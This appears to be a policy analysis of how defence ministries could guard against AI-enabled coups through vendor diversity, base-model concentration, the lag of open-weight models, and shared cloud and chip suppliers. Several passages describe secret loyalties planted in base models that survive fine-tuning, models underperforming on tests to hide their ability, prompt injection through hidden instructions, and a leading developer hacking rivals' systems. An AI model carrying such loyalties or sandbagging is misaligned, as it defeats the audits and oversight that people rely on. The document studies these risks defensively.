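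| Compression | Vendor or an intermediary | Size and speed, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on the vendor's data | Vendor | Skill at particular tasks, tone and refusals |
| Instructions and connected software | Vendor or integrator | The model's task, the data it sees and the machines it can operate |
| Installation and updates | Vendor and armed forces | Who can give orders, override the model or replace it |

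The vendor controls the later steps, which can greatly change a model's visible behaviour. They can turn a chatbot into a competent drone pilot that no longer refuses to discuss weapons. But hidden behaviour in a base model can survive further training, so a vendor may pass on a loyalty it doesn't know about.

The vendor can still limit the damage with the software around the model. For example, the vendor can prevent the model from operating more than a few machines or require a human to approve each attack. These limits work only if a plotter can't remove them, and they are less reassuring if the vendor used the same base model to write that software.

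Inspecting an open model's weights is of limited help, because they are billions of numbers and nobody can reliably detect a hidden loyalty in them. The training data might reveal more, but developers increasingly keep it private. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and only 39 per cent in 2025.

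Open weights help auditors because many outside teams can test the exact file that the army will use. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers could replace the version that passed the tests.

After discovering a loyalty, the ministry would still have to find every system built on the corrupted model. Even the signatories of the July letter concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

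### Four vendors and two base models

Suppose a ministry buys a quarter of its armed systems from each of four companies. Three of the companies fine-tune the same open model, and the fourth uses a different one. The ministry then has four vendors but depends on only two base models, one of which underlies three quarters of its armed systems.

The table uses the same made-up 5 per cent risk as before. The first column assumes each vendor has a separate 5 per cent chance of obeying a plotter. The second assumes that the risk lies entirely in the base models and that fine-tuning does not remove it.

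| | Four independent vendors | The same vendors on two base models |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the force (per cent) | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 75, 25 |
| HHI | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Effective number | 4 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a plotter controls at least half the force (per cent) | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Chance that a plotter controls the whole force (per cent) | under 0.001 | 0.25 |

A plotter who has corrupted model A controls three quarters of the force. The chance of losing at least half of it is therefore 5 per cent, the same as with a single vendor.

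This is the worst case for derivatives, since some plotters will be inside the vendors. If each base model and each vendor separately had a 2.5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of losing at least half the force would be about 3 per cent. That is lower than with one vendor but twice as high as with four independent ones.

If one of the three companies moved to a third base model, model A would still run half the force, so the ministry would also have to cut the combined share of the two companies still using model A. The working threshold of three independent vendors, each with less than half of the armed systems, has to apply to base models as well as companies.

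A ministry may not know which base models its vendors use. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government, turned out to be a version of DeepSeek V3. The evidence was in its configuration files, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Another model with Japanese government funding, from the company Abeja, builds on Qwen, and so does Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion. An army supplied by both Abeja and the makers of Sea-Lion would depend on a single base model, even though the vendors come from different countries.

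Intermediaries make it harder to trace which original model a vendor's product is built on. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt copies of other developers' models, many of them Qwen. A vendor could truthfully tell the ministry that it used Unsloth's files without revealing whose model they contained. A corrupt intermediary could also tamper with the copies it distributes, giving the vendors that use them another shared weakness.

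### Independence of operation and independence of origin

Open weights let a vendor run and change its model without the original developer's permission, but the model is independent of rivals' models in origin only if they come from different developers, which open weights don't ensure.

Independence of operation protects an army if the base developer goes bankrupt, objects to a war or comes under pressure from a president to shut its models down. It also stops someone who takes over the developer from sending a malicious update to drones already in service. Three companies running copies of model A count as three vendors against all of these dangers, and against a chief executive who corrupts only his own company's version.

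But they count as only one vendor when the threat is something that happened to model A before they downloaded it. A plotter could use a loyalty already in the weights without contacting the developer's servers, as long as he could get his instruction to the models.

A foreign base model might be safer in one respect, because the head of a Chinese laboratory has little prospect of taking power in the United States and can't know which drones will carry his model. He or his government could still use a hidden behaviour in the model to disable those drones in a war, or to help an American plotter. Most defence ministries would reasonably consider that risk worse than depending on a domestic company.

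### How concentrated the base models are

Longpre and colleagues studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. By 2025, developers outside the top twenty had more than half, even when the researchers credited downloads of derivative models to the base model's developer.

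The data include image generators and small models that sort text, neither of which could run an army's systems, so they overstate the number of useful suppliers. The supply of large language models is more concentrated. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese base models, according to a Stanford analysis described by The Decoder. By August 2026, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all Meta's models combined, and nearly twice as many as Google's.

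Chinese models also accounted for 41 per cent of all downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face findings that Chinese laboratories had the strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026 up to August.

These figures show what developers in general choose and leave out private deployments, where any military use would be. An army that refuses Chinese models can still find several models to build on. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 American laboratories releasing high-quality ones in November 2025, roughly as many as in China. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. Strong base models are in short supply outside China, though how strong a model a vendor needs is a separate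 question.

Vendors may also converge on the same base model for good commercial reasons. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company that adapts a model learns its strengths and failures, which makes the next version from the same family cheaper to adapt. A company that switches to another family has to learn some of this again. A ministry that wants its vendors to use different bases may therefore have to pay some of them to avoid the most popular one.

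### Who pays for open models

A developer that gives a model away still has to recover the cost of training it some other way, and its reasons for releasing weights can change.

Alibaba charges companies to run Qwen on its cloud and has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. Nvidia can afford to give models away because people need chips to run any model. Reflection has no cloud or chip business to fund its models. It had not yet released a model when it signed its Pentagon agreement, although it was reportedly seeking to raise money at a $25 billion valuation.

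Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show why a developer might become less open. If it expects customers to leave for a rival anyway, it does best to release everything and charge a high fee while they stay. Once customers' experience with its model makes them worth keeping, it holds back information that would help them switch. When that experience becomes valuable enough, the developer can be more open again, though not completely.

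In the same theoretical model, subsidies can backfire. Under some conditions, when a government subsidises the use of an AI model, its developer raises the fee by more than the subsidy and releases less. A ministry could avoid this by paying for a base model directly and requiring its release. But it would then be funding a developer, which open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

Some leading developers have already pulled back from releasing open weights. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, though it released another open model that summer. In November, Alibaba, whose models have the most derivatives, withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

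Other Chinese developers still release weights but remove some of the abilities an army might want. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A vendor might be able to train these abilities back in, but a small company may lack the expertise and data to do so.

If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, nobody could take back the copies people had already downloaded. A ministry could keep using those copies in place of the missing vendors, but they would gradually fall behind newer models and become less useful.

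### Licences and government restrictions

A licence can forbid military use even when anyone can download the weights. Meta's terms for Llama did so until November 2024, when it made an exception for American security agencies and their contractors. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restriction. A determined army could ignore a licence, but a private vendor would risk being sued. Developers can impose stricter terms on their next model, but they can't revoke a permissive licence like Apache's for copies already released under it.

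China's government may limit the supply of open-weight models more than any licence does. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. The controls would cover the models' weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic export licences. The consultation ran until 15 November, as Shivam noted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

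By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). That suggests Beijing wants to supervise open releases rather than end them. But Thorbecke points out in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing has shown it could end them.

In July, the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over alleged theft of American technology. US lawmakers had also proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so a strict version of that rule could make it illegal for American companies to release open models.

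The American rule introduced in November 2026 restricts computing power rather than models. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not stop anyone from downloading Qwen, but it could leave Chinese laboratories with fewer or weaker models to release.

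### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether companies that build on the same base model count as separate vendors. They would give several companies a base model with a hidden behaviour that only the researchers know about, and have each company build a product using its own data and its usual security checks. Other companies would do the same with different base models. The researchers would then measure how often the same behaviour appeared in two products at once.

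If products that share a base model failed together no more often than products with different bases, derivatives could be counted as separate vendors, and open weights could supply most of the missing ones. If the behaviour kept reappearing in products built on the same base, only the bases should be counted. The test would have to include behaviours designed to be hard to remove, because a real plotter would use one of those. Until derivatives pass such a test, a ministry should count base models when guarding against secret loyalties. The number of companies is the right count only for guarding against the loss of a supplier.

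## Whether a trailing developer can balance the leader

Most of the companies a ministry could add to its list of vendors have weaker AI than the leader. Those that build on open-weight models are usually several months behind. They may still be useful counterweights, because stopping a coup involves several jobs, only some of which require AI as good as the plotter's.

### Four jobs for a counterweight

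A counterweight can detect a plot, refuse to join it, deny it a quick success or defeat it in a fight.

Of the ways a trailing developer's model could balance the leader's, refusing unlawful orders takes the least capability. If a general orders a drone to surround parliament, it only has to stay in its hangar, which even a clumsy drone can do. The model must recognise the order as unlawful, and Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade it to comply. But whether the model refuses depends more on its training than on its ability.

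GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows that a model can be highly capable but have weak safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on its own offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A ministry could therefore buy a model that is nearly as capable as the leader's but will help almost anyone.

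Preventing a plotter from succeeding quickly also takes much less than parity with the leading developer. Coups depend on looking inevitable, so a force that holds the doors of parliament for two days, or keeps the army's radios working, gives everyone else time to find out what is happening. Its machines have to survive, run without the leading developer's network and be hard to remove, but they don't have to destroy anything. Some safeguards need no AI. For example, Forethought proposes hard-coded off-switches for autonomous weapons, which would work even if the weapon's neural network misbehaved.

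Detection takes the most ability when the goal is to find a secret loyalty in the leader's model before the army deploys it. Better access can partly make up for an auditor's weaker ability. Forethought recommends letting auditors see the training data, the code and its edit history, because planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces there. It also wants developers to share their best AI research tools with auditors. That would reduce the auditors' lag behind the leader, but they would be relying on a tool made by the company they were investigating. Spotting a coup already under way is much easier, since basic equipment such as radar is enough to notice that five hundred drones have left their base.

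The outcome of a fight depends on both the quality and the number of each side's machines, so a trailing vendor might make up for worse machines by having more of them.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag by finding the earliest leading model that did as well as the follower's newest one and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

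Other tests concentrate on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks, each for a particular skill. AISI also had them attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such networks, and none has active defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer hacking figure, from October, for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

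| Follower | Measure | Leading model it matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Epoch AI's general index | Claude Fable 5.2 | under 1 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Epoch AI's general index | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | Various | 4 on average |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
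| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | Various | 6 to 7 |

The leading closed developers' models are much closer to each other in capability than open-weight models are to any of them. The top three developers were within four points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index in November, but nobody seems to have converted that gap into a lag in months.

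The open-weight figures probably understate the lag, because they measure how long ago the leaders passed the follower's level, not how far they have gone since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on Artificial Analysis' index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5, which was already out when GLM-5.2 was released, scored 60. Forethought also points out that developers use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

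Public tests can be misleading too. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding abilities lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag in hacking ability of six to ten months through most of 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. But Epoch's average lag in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and its October 2026 figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. In November, Zvi described the gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis' index as very large.

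### What a few months are worth

A lag of four months matters more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months. The leader's advantage is then:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Advantage if task length doubles every 4 months | Advantage if progress is five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | about 430 times |
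| 12 months | 8 times | about 33,000 times |

The last column applies if the follower still needs the same number of months to reach the leader's present level. That would happen if only the leader's research sped up at first, perhaps because its AI had started doing the work. In the four months that the follower took to reach that level, the leader would double its ability five more times. If both companies sped up on the same day, the follower would need 24 days to cover the same ground, and the leader's advantage would stay at a factor of two.

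A model that can finish an eight-hour programming job won't necessarily fly a drone twice as well as one that can only finish a four-hour job. How much a lag matters also depends heavily on the task. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 93, but only 21 per cent to Mythos Preview's 57 on a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

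The leader's advantage may be smaller aboard a drone than in a data centre. A drone that can't count on a radio link has to carry its own computer, which is too small for the best models, so both sides' drones would probably use models below the frontier. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release. The leader's advantage would probably show more in planning and hacking.

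### Making up for quality with numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle between two forces that can aim at each other. Suppose one side has *A* machines that each destroy enemy machines at rate *a*, and the other has *B* machines with rate *b*. Their losses are:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the higher effectiveness × number² wins. This is Lanchester's square law. Number is squared because a larger force does more damage and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

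If a trailing vendor's machines are a quarter as effective as the leader's, it needs twice as many to fight the leader to a draw. Two thousand of them match a thousand of the leader's, because ¼ × 2,000² = 1,000². If three vendors have equal numbers of machines, the two loyal ones have that two-to-one advantage when they fight together, so they could hold off a leader whose machines were four times as effective. If the leader can fight them one after the other, it beats both as long as its machines are more than twice as effective.

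Under the same law, if the leader's machines are *q* times as effective as everyone else's, a ministry must keep the leader's share of its force below 1 ÷ (1 + √*q*) to be safe.

| Effectiveness of the leader's machines relative to the rest | Largest safe share for the leader (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 4 | 33 |
| 9 | 25 |
| 32 | 15 |

The working rule that no vendor should supply half or more of the armed systems is therefore safe only if all the vendors are equally good. A ministry should buy less from the leader the further ahead it is, although a procurement office would normally buy more.

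The square law does not hold where only a few machines can reach the enemy at a time, as in a narrow street or a corridor. Strength is then closer to effectiveness × number, and a force that is a quarter as effective needs four times as many machines to match its opponent. This linear rule may describe a coup better, since plotters usually have to take particular buildings. The safe share for a leader with four times the effectiveness would then be 20 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

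The law does not predict the outcome of a cyber attack. One flaw in a control program may let an attacker take over every drone that runs it, so two thousand drones are no safer than one. A larger fleet could even put the trailing vendor at a disadvantage, because the attacker gains every drone it captures.

### How a leader could avoid a fair fight

Forethought fears that a developer with a large lead might be able to hack the other vendors' machines instead of having to beat them in battle. CAISI's results give this some support, since GLM-5.2 trailed badly at building attacks.

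Trailing models may also be easier to hijack, which an attacker does by hiding instructions in an email or document that the model reads. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack worked on GLM-5.2. But when CAISI used an automated system to keep devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood fewer attempts than the closed American models did.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as useful time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities from an open one. But if the leader is the attacker, the lag helps the attacker, and the trailing vendor is exposed until its own tools catch up.

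The leader could also win before any fighting began, by planting a secret loyalty in a model that weaker auditors would miss. Forethought adds that such a model could deliberately underperform on tests, so the other vendors might not know how far behind they were.

The leader could become the army's main supplier simply because its weapons were better. Forethought expects that one project's AI could eventually do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A defense ministry facing a war would find it hard to keep buying from the trailing developer.

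Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Whether that is possible depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving and how much the project relies on outsiders. The note calls this scenario speculative and acknowledges that progress might hit bottlenecks and that competitors might soon catch up.

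### What a trailing vendor has in its favour

Some people think a lag matters less because coups happen in the physical world, where the leading developer can use only the machines it has already built, however good its software is. Forethought agrees that building a military force today is slow and visible and takes many people. Its scenario of a secret robot army requires AI that can run factories without human workers, so existing hardware should protect a state until such AI exists.

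The government can also resist in ways that don't depend on AI. *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up dominating the world, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. These powers offer no reassurance if the president is plotting with the company's chief executive. A weaker state might also threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment that the leading country needs, until it got access to that country's model.

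Defenders can also prepare by keeping their most important systems off networks. They can use the leader's hacking tools to find flaws before the army deploys anything, as Forethought recommends. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model during the July attack suggests that a trailing model is useful in responding to a breach, but it doesn't show that such a model could have prevented the breach.

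More computing can make up for a weaker model. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study of AI hacking, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers re-ran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The study found that the length had recently been doubling every 5.7 months, so the increase equals about ten months of progress. Part of the gain may be luck, since only the failures got another try.

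Trailing models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a defender could afford about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run.

But extra computing power doesn't always help. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's attack and then stalled, even though each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. The leader can also buy more computing power, and usually has more money to spend on it.

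The argument from hardware seems strong for refusal and denial, at least until AI can run factories. It is weak for detection, because more drones don't help anyone find a loyalty hidden in a rival's model. Hacking is the biggest uncertainty, and it matters for denial as well as fighting, since a vendor that has lost control of its machines can't use them to hold anything.

### Whether pauses narrow the gap

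If the leader stops training for two months while the others keep working, a four-month lag should shrink to about two months. A pause that applies to every developer doesn't change the lag.

Followers may also have to pause once their models become dangerous. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI*, 2026). Two weeks adds little to a lag of six or seven months, but stricter checks could take longer.

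Whether a pause helps rivals catch up also depends on what the leader pauses. If it delays only the release of a finished model, it can keep using that model for its own research while its rivals have nothing new to distill. The published lag would shrink because researchers would be comparing followers with the leader's older model, but the true lag would grow. A ministry that wants a pause to help its other vendors should check that the leader has also stopped training.

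### How large a lag is too large

No study has established how far behind a developer can fall before it can no longer balance the leader, so any figure is a judgement. It makes sense to state the lag in doublings of ability, because a lag of the same number of months is a much larger gap in ability when progress is fast.

Having more hardware and greater numbers should not be expected to balance the leader once it is about three doublings ahead in ability. That lead is a year if ability doubles every four months, but only about ten weeks if progress is five times faster. If the lead made its machines eight times as effective, they could match those of all the other vendors combined while making up about a quarter of the force. By then the leader could probably also hack systems that the other vendors believed were secure.

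If at least two rivals stay within half a doubling of the leader (about two months at the slower pace) and have full access to audit its models, people who share Forethought's worry should concede that trailing developers can balance it. A leader with such a small advantage would have little reason to expect its hacking to work everywhere or a planted loyalty to go unnoticed.

OpenAI and Anthropic are within that limit of each other, and Google probably is too. Vendors that depend on open-weight models are one to two doublings behind, which puts them in the disputed range. A ministry could use them to guard buildings and keep communications running, but shouldn't rely on them to audit the leader. Before giving them those jobs, it should run an exercise in which the leader's best model tries to take over their machines, and repeat it whenever the leader trains a new model.

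## Chips, clouds and investors that rival developers share

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but both rent computing power from Amazon and Microsoft and have taken investment from them. How much a shared supplier weakens the balance between vendors depends on what the supplier could do to them during a coup, and how quickly.

### From the cloud to the chip factory

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips designed for the huge amount of arithmetic that AI requires. Thousands of them sit in a data centre, and developers usually rent them from a cloud company. A factory prints an accelerator's processor with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to fast memory called high-bandwidth memory.

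Chip supply is much more concentrated than cloud computing supply. The figures below come from Akimitsu and describe the 2025 market, except the cloud figures, which are for the third quarter of 2026.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Share (per cent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 61 together | about 7 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia | 86 | under 1.4 |
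| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced chip factories | Factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's | 92 | under 1.2 (countries) |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100 | 1 |

Akimitsu put the three largest clouds at a combined 63 per cent of the market. TelecomTV's more recent *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) puts Amazon at 26 per cent, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16, a total of 61. Smaller companies are gaining a little. SpaceXAI now has 3 per cent and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, has 2, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

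The effective number of seven clouds is based on all cloud business, including websites and office files. An army has fewer to choose from because it needs a cloud that is cleared for its secrets. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, covers every level of classification up to top secret, and it went to only four companies in 2022: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A developer that rents from half a dozen clouds for its ordinary customers may have only one that runs the army's copy of its model.

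Akimitsu argues that the danger in the most concentrated layers is losing an input, not paying more for it. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only about 1 per cent, but the product can't be made if the input is unavailable. Gallium, for example, accounts for a negligible share of a chip's cost, and China produces about 99 per cent of the world's supply.

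### Who supplies and part-owns whom

| Developer | Where its models run | Main chips | Suppliers that have invested in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others | Google, Nvidia, Amazon, AMD | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Nvidia, with AMD, Amazon and others being added | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
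| Google | Its own data centres | Its own | None |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres | Mostly Nvidia | None |
| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres | Nvidia | Nvidia (in xAI), Google (in SpaceX, 2015) |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion and Nvidia promised $30 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). A few months earlier, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

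Google competes with Anthropic, but it also rents computing to Anthropic, designs many of the chips it uses and owns part of it. Anthropic has avoided depending on Nvidia partly by relying on Google's chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). TPUs account for just over half of the roughly $800 billion in deals that Tom's Hardware lists from Anthropic's prospectus, and Nvidia's chips account for a little under a third.

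OpenAI started with a narrower range of chip suppliers. In autumn 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that everything OpenAI did ran on Nvidia (Sowa, *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*). OpenAI has since ordered chips from AMD and Cerebras, and is designing its own with Broadcom. It has also agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (Verdict, *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, 2026). In November it took another 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from a smaller cloud company (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026).

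The building that houses a developer's chips can belong to yet another company. SoftBank, which holds about 13 per cent of OpenAI (Sina, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026), is also becoming its landlord. The largest of these leases is for a 10-gigawatt data centre campus (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). At an earlier site in Texas, SoftBank's company owns the project, while OpenAI decides how to arrange, cool and power the chips (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*).

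### What a supplier could do in a crisis

A cloud host can act fastest because it controls the machines that run the model. It can shut the model down, replace the model's files with another version, add instructions that the user never sees, or drop messages between the model and the drones. Some newer accelerators encrypt data while they work on it, which makes secret tampering harder, but the host can still cut the power.

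Cloud companies have cut off customers before. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance. The rest of Israel's military kept its Microsoft services, so a cloud company can evidently cut off just one part of an armed force.

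A landlord that doesn't run the servers can turn off the electricity or the network connection, but would find it much harder to alter a model.

Investors depend on people to carry out what they want, and those people may refuse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman returned within five days. The offer mattered largely because nearly all the employees were threatening to accept it, so the episode is better evidence that an investor can apply pressure quickly than that such pressure works on its own.

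Anthropic's investors have few votes they could use to put pressure on it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, a founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. This protects Anthropic from pressure by Amazon and Google. It would not protect against a plot by the founders, although they would still have to deal with the trust's directors.

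Amazon and Google could also increase their economic stakes in Anthropic. Amazon has about 9 per cent and holds notes that could convert into another 11 per cent, while Google has at least 6.6 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Agreements limit Amazon to 12 per cent and Google to just under 15 per cent, but each company can waive its own limit.

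Investors have more influence over a developer that is short of money. Amazon initially committed only $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. The rest reportedly depended on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026)). Anthropic can pay part of its rent to Broadcom with notes whose interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent if it misses revenue conditions (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026)). Terms like these could influence a developer's plans over several months, but they are unlikely to determine what its drones do on a given night.

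A chip designer would take even longer to disrupt a developer's work. If Nvidia refused to sell to a developer, the accelerators already in the developer's data centres would keep working for years, though they would gradually become less secure without new software. A malicious update could do damage sooner, but someone at the data centre would have to install it.

Chip factories and their suppliers are further removed from AI developers. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC. Doing so would stop production of the most advanced chips, but chips TSMC had already delivered would keep working.

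| Supplier | Strongest move | Time before it affects the forces |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Shut down or alter a model | Minutes |
| Data-centre owner | Cut power or connections | Minutes to hours |
| Investor | Withhold money or press managers | Days to months |
| Chip designer | Stop deliveries and software support | Months to years |
| Chip factories, memory makers and ASML | Stop production | Months to years, after existing stocks run out |

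Ranking these suppliers by how soon their failure would matter to an army almost reverses the ranking by concentration. ASML has no competitor, but an army could fight for years without its help. Cloud providers are far less concentrated, but the failure of one could matter within minutes. A ministry should therefore worry about clouds first when planning for a coup, which may be over in days, though chip factories would matter more in a long war.

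### If someone could switch chips off remotely

Proposals to control chips after their sale could change this order. They are mostly meant to stop smuggling or to enforce limits on AI training, and they differ in how much power they would give whoever controls the chips.

The mildest proposal would require chips to report their approximate location. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require this for advanced chips that American companies export. A location check can't stop a chip from working, so it would not change the ranking.

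A stronger design would make each chip require a licence that its maker or a regulator renews periodically. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed such licences in a 2024 report on governing chips. If licences lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly across the month, it would take about 15 days for half the chips to stop once the issuer quit renewing, which is probably too late to decide a coup. With one-day licences, the issuer could disable every chip by the next day.

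An outright kill switch would let a chip designer cut off developers as quickly as a cloud host could. It could also affect many more of them, since Nvidia makes 86 per cent of accelerators and no cloud provider has more than 26 per cent of the cloud market.

Nvidia opposes building kill switches into its chips, arguing in August 2025 that they would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The company has an interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but the argument seems right for military hardware. If a state requires remote controls on exported chips, it should leave them out of the chips its own forces use.

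### Four developers, two clouds and one chip designer

Suppose four developers, A to D, each supply the AI for a quarter of a country's armed systems. Every system needs a live connection to its model in a data centre. Cloud X hosts A, B and C, cloud Y hosts D, and all four run on chips from one designer. The ministry wants to know the smallest set of suppliers whose failure would stop more than half of the systems.

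| Arrangement | Stopped if X fails (per cent) | If Y fails | If both fail | Smallest set of clouds that stops most of the force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C on X, D on Y | 75 | 25 | 100 | X alone |
| A and B on X, C and D on Y | 50 | 50 | 100 | X and Y |
| A on X, D on Y, B and C on the forces' own hardware | 25 | 25 | 50 | None |

In the first arrangement the ministry has four developers, but cloud X alone can stop three quarters of the force. If C moves to cloud Y, either cloud can still stop half the force, but both must fail before most of it stops. If B and C run on hardware that the forces own, half the force keeps working even if both clouds fail.

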